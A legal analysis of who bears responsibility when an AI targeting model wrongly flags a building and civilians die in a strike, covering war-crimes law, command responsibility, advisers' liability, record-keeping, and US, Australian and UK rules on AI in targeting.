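Suppose that the commander in the warehouse example did not wait for the drone flight at dawn, and an aircraft struck the building at 9.40 p.m. The vision model had mistaken a grain store for an ammunition store, and nine people from the families in the loading bay died. The technical adviser had told the commander that the model "struggles in snow", but not that only about one flag in four was right, or that the model could not detect people under a roof. The commander approved the strike after the lawyer advised that it was lawful, assuming that the informant and the intercepted call were separate sources.

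The strike was unlawful because the law requires every feasible check and the commander could have waited for the drone. A state can break the law of armed conflict through its forces' carelessness, but whether anyone committed a war crime depends on what that person knew and intended.

### The commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The commander decided on the attack, so the commander had that duty, whatever the advisers said. It is less clear who counts as a planner. A technical adviser who explains error rates probably does not. An adviser who sets the score at which the software flags a building as a possible target helps choose what the force attacks, and a court could well call that planning.

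The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely believed that the building held shells and that nobody was inside did neither, even if the belief was careless. Additional Protocol I refers to "wilful" attacks on civilians. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that "wilful" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. On that reading the commander is at greater legal risk, because he or she heard that the model performed poorly in snow and did not ask how poorly.

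Military discipline covers lesser faults. In American military law, simple neglect can count as dereliction of duty. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not known they were hitting a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced a criminal trial.

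### The commander's superiors

Command responsibility makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had warning of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Here it concerns the general above the commander. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, uses the term more broadly, for a commander's responsibility for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed". Strictly, the doctrine covers subordinates, not software. If nobody at the headquarters committed a crime, the general has no subordinate's crime to answer for, although the protocol also allows disciplinary penalties for lesser breaches.

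Courts have disagreed about how much a superior must find out. Article 86 of the protocol applies to superiors who knew of a breach or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges decided that a superior who lacks such information is not criminally liable just for failing to look for it. The Rome Statute's test is whether a military commander "should have known", and in 2009 ICC judges read those words as a duty to stay actively informed.

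A general who never asks for error reports is therefore safer under the tribunal's test than under the ICC's. But a general who has a log showing six mistaken strikes on snow-covered buildings in a month would find it hard to call a seventh a surprise. If the staff keep attacking without further checks, it also becomes harder to call their mistakes honest.

### The advisers

Neither adviser decided to attack. To convict one of them as an accomplice, a court would generally have to find that they knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's crime. The Rome Statute goes further and requires that the helper acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. If the commander committed no crime, the advisers cannot be accomplices. Even if the commander did commit a crime, a lawyer who gave wrong advice in good faith is not an accomplice.

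Lawyers can still be held criminally responsible for their work. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, head of the German high command's legal department, for his part in drafting criminal orders, including one that let troops shoot suspected Soviet partisans without trial. A lawyer who certified the warehouse as a lawful target while knowing that it sheltered only families would be in a position similar to Lehmann's. The lawyer in the example failed to ask whether two sources were really one, which is poor work but far less serious than knowingly certifying an unlawful target.

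A technical adviser who leaves out information is usually criminally liable only if they had a duty to speak and knew what would probably follow. An engineer who forgets to tell the commander that the model cannot detect what is under a roof has given a poor briefing. Hiding test results to protect a contract is far worse, but an engineer who does so may still not be guilty of a war crime if they did not know that the attack would hit civilians.

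The professional consequences also differ among advisers. American military lawyers hold civilian licences that a state bar can take away, whereas data scientists have no equivalent licence. An officer in the technical post would face military discipline for neglect, while a contractor's employee might only lose the job.

### The state

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Under Article 91 of the protocol, and under a 1907 Hague convention that also binds the United States, a state at war is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. If a commander skips a check, the state is responsible, whether the reason was impatience, bad advice or trust in software the state had bought.

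In practice, victims rarely have a court where they can bring a claim, and states often pay without admitting fault. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and called the payment voluntary. If the staff at the warehouse had made every feasible check and still been wrong, many lawyers would say that the state had not broken the law. The families would then depend entirely on voluntary payments.

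### Does having a technical adviser raise the standard?

Courts judge a commander's decision by the standard of a reasonable commander, without hindsight. The judges in the Galić case referred to a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

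Having a technical adviser probably raises the standard for what a commander should have known, because it changes what information is reasonably available. A commander without one could fairly say that nobody at the headquarters knew how to turn a score of 0.91 into a probability. But if an adviser there can answer in two minutes, a reasonable commander with the whole night to decide would ask.

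It does so only for advice the adviser could have given in time. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that a partner country's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The lawyer gets 30 of those seconds. Nobody could read a test report in that time, but the commander could have asked for one when the software arrived.

The partial warning makes the commander's position worse. "It struggles in snow" is enough to prompt the question "How much?", even though it does not tell the commander that the flag is probably wrong. A commander who had heard nothing might reasonably have assumed the tests went well. The commander was also the one who could put off the strike, although this judgment seems harsh when the adviser gave the poor briefing.

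Some commanders may conclude that they are safer without an adviser, but this incentive is weaker than it looks. A commander who asked an adviser sensible questions has a good defence even if the answer was wrong. Without an adviser, the commander still has to explain why they trusted a number they did not understand. Declining an available adviser is also hard to defend, because the commander chose not to use information they could have had.

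### Do more advisers mean that nobody is to blame?

Each extra adviser gives the others one more person to blame. After the warehouse strike, those involved can deflect blame with statements that could all be true. The technical adviser can say that they mentioned the snow. The lawyer can say that they relied on the intelligence staff for the facts. The commander can say that two specialists were present and neither objected. The software company can say, as Palantir did after the strike on the school in Minab, that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

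A criminal court has to find one person who knew enough to be guilty, which is hard when the relevant knowledge is divided among several people. Suppose an analyst had heard that families in the district were looking for shelter, the technical adviser knew that the model could not detect people indoors, and the commander knew that the strike could wait. None of them knew all three facts, though anyone who had could hardly have justified the attack.

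The best reply is that without the technical adviser, nobody at the headquarters would have known about the model's blind spot. The staff failed to pass on what they knew. Similarly, before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer doubted the target's location and telephoned staff in Europe about it, but nobody who heard the doubt stopped the strike, according to testimony to Congress by George Tenet, then the director of the CIA. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. A written warning in the target file might have reached the person who decided, and would at least have shown who had ignored it.

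Advisers therefore make responsibility easier to trace if they inform the commander in writing, but harder to trace if they approve the strike, as with the green paddles in Baghdad. If the adviser writes that about 18 of 67 flags are correct, and the commander must explain in writing why the evidence is still sufficient, then the person who makes the decision also knows how reliable the flags are.

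A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security. This would prevent a headquarters from answering that its process had approved the strike, though it would not guarantee that the commander had enough time or information to decide well. Without a designated commander, responsibility can be unclear even after people are punished. The 16 penalties after the Kunduz strike could mean that the military held many people to account or that nobody bore the main blame.

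### What should the record contain?

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require AI targeting systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records could help engineers find out why the model mistook grain for shells, but would not show what the adviser told the commander. Just Security likewise finds that the Senate proposals give little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision.

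The Cove suggests a record that names the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any concern about the training data. It also suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's identifier and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. For the warehouse, a useful record would contain:

- the software version, the score threshold and a copy of the screen the commander saw
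- the date and origin of each image and report
- the technical adviser's warning, in numbers where possible, including what the model cannot detect
- the lawyer's advice and the facts it assumed
- the checks that were still possible, how long each would take, and the commander's reason for not waiting
- the time at which each person opened the file, and the time of approval

The copy of the screen matters because developers may replace the model within months, and investigators could then be unable to reproduce what it showed. The most revealing entry here would have been the one requiring the commander to explain in writing why the strike could not wait until dawn, because there was no good explanation.

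Records also have drawbacks. An adviser who expects a prosecutor to read the file may add so many caveats that the commander misses the serious one. The Cove's proposed script for legal officers is a good remedy. It ends with the question "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?", so the adviser has to pick the doubt that matters most. A harder problem is that a general may not want a log that proves they had been warned. Commanders should therefore not decide whether to keep one, and investigators from outside the headquarters should be able to read it.

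### The American defence bill

Section 1647 of the Senate committee's draft covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the operational context. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

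The power to stop the use of force matters a great deal for an autonomous weapon, but much less for decision-support software. The commander at the warehouse had full power to stop the strike but did not see the reason to. The draft's training requirement is more useful in such a case, because staff would learn to question, override or disengage the system. A separate section would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects whether troops keep essential skills.

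The Senate draft would also create an incident repository covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might not capture a case like Minab, where the software may have worked as designed. Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too much on a system. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, Liang reports.

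The House's section 1524 would instead make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force. This would include software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The update would have to address human responsibility, training and the ability to audit decisions, but the Pentagon would decide most of the details. Another House provision, section 1502, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

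None of these provisions was law on 9 December 2026. By mid-October the House bill had passed the full chamber, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 8 December the two chambers failed to agree on a compromise and introduced competing texts (Cole 2026, *Competing defense bills emerge*). The AI sections could still change or be dropped. For example, Republicans in both chambers had voted in earlier versions to rename the Pentagon the Department of War, but neither December text does so.

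### Directives, doctrine and other countries' policies

Directive 3000.09 binds Pentagon staff, but it is not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. The current edition, from 2023, covers weapon systems, so it does not cover a platform like Maven when the platform only recommends a target. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

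In January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If vendors can't set other limits, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies restrict how the models are used, so legal advice matters more. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need oversight from Congress, but he expected restrictions to be difficult to loosen promptly as the tools improve.

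A separate Pentagon directive on the law of war requires legal advisers at all levels of command. The 2018 edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon has since revised, also includes consulting them among staffs' duties, but it does not provide for a specialist to explain AI models. Such doctrine is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances.

Australia's March 2026 policy requires that military AI be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls in proportion to the risk. It repeats the treaty duty to review new weapons for lawfulness. But according to an article in The Cove, neither the policy nor Australia's published doctrine defines the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation. The article suggests deciding when an updated model needs a new legal review, a question legal scholars are still working on.

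The UK's rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, are binding within the Ministry of Defence and call for "appropriate human oversight". They also require defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, who oversee programmes rather than individual strikes. The UK and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 82 requires them to provide lawyers.

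Allies may use the same software under different rules. The Cove argues that, in practice, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whatever standard the partner has built into its tool, although they still answer to Australian law. Australian commanders therefore particularly need their own technical adviser, who can ask the partner for its test results before the operation starts.

The ICRC's recommendation of multidisciplinary advisers comes closest to asking for technical advisers, but it is not binding.

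| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Technical adviser required? | Legal adviser required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 82 and customary law | Yes, on states | No | Yes, when necessary |
| Senate sections 1647 and 1653 | Not law on 9 December 2026 | No | No, but systems need legal review |
| House section 1524 | Not law on 9 December 2026 | No | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Within the Pentagon | No | No, but weapons need legal review |
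| US joint targeting doctrine (2018, since revised) | Authoritative, with exceptions | No | Staffs should consult one |
| ICRC recommendations (2025) | No | Recommends multidisciplinary advisers | Already required by treaty and custom |
| Australian policy (2026) | Within the defence department | None specified | Through Article 82 |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | Within the Ministry of Defence | No | Through Article 82 |
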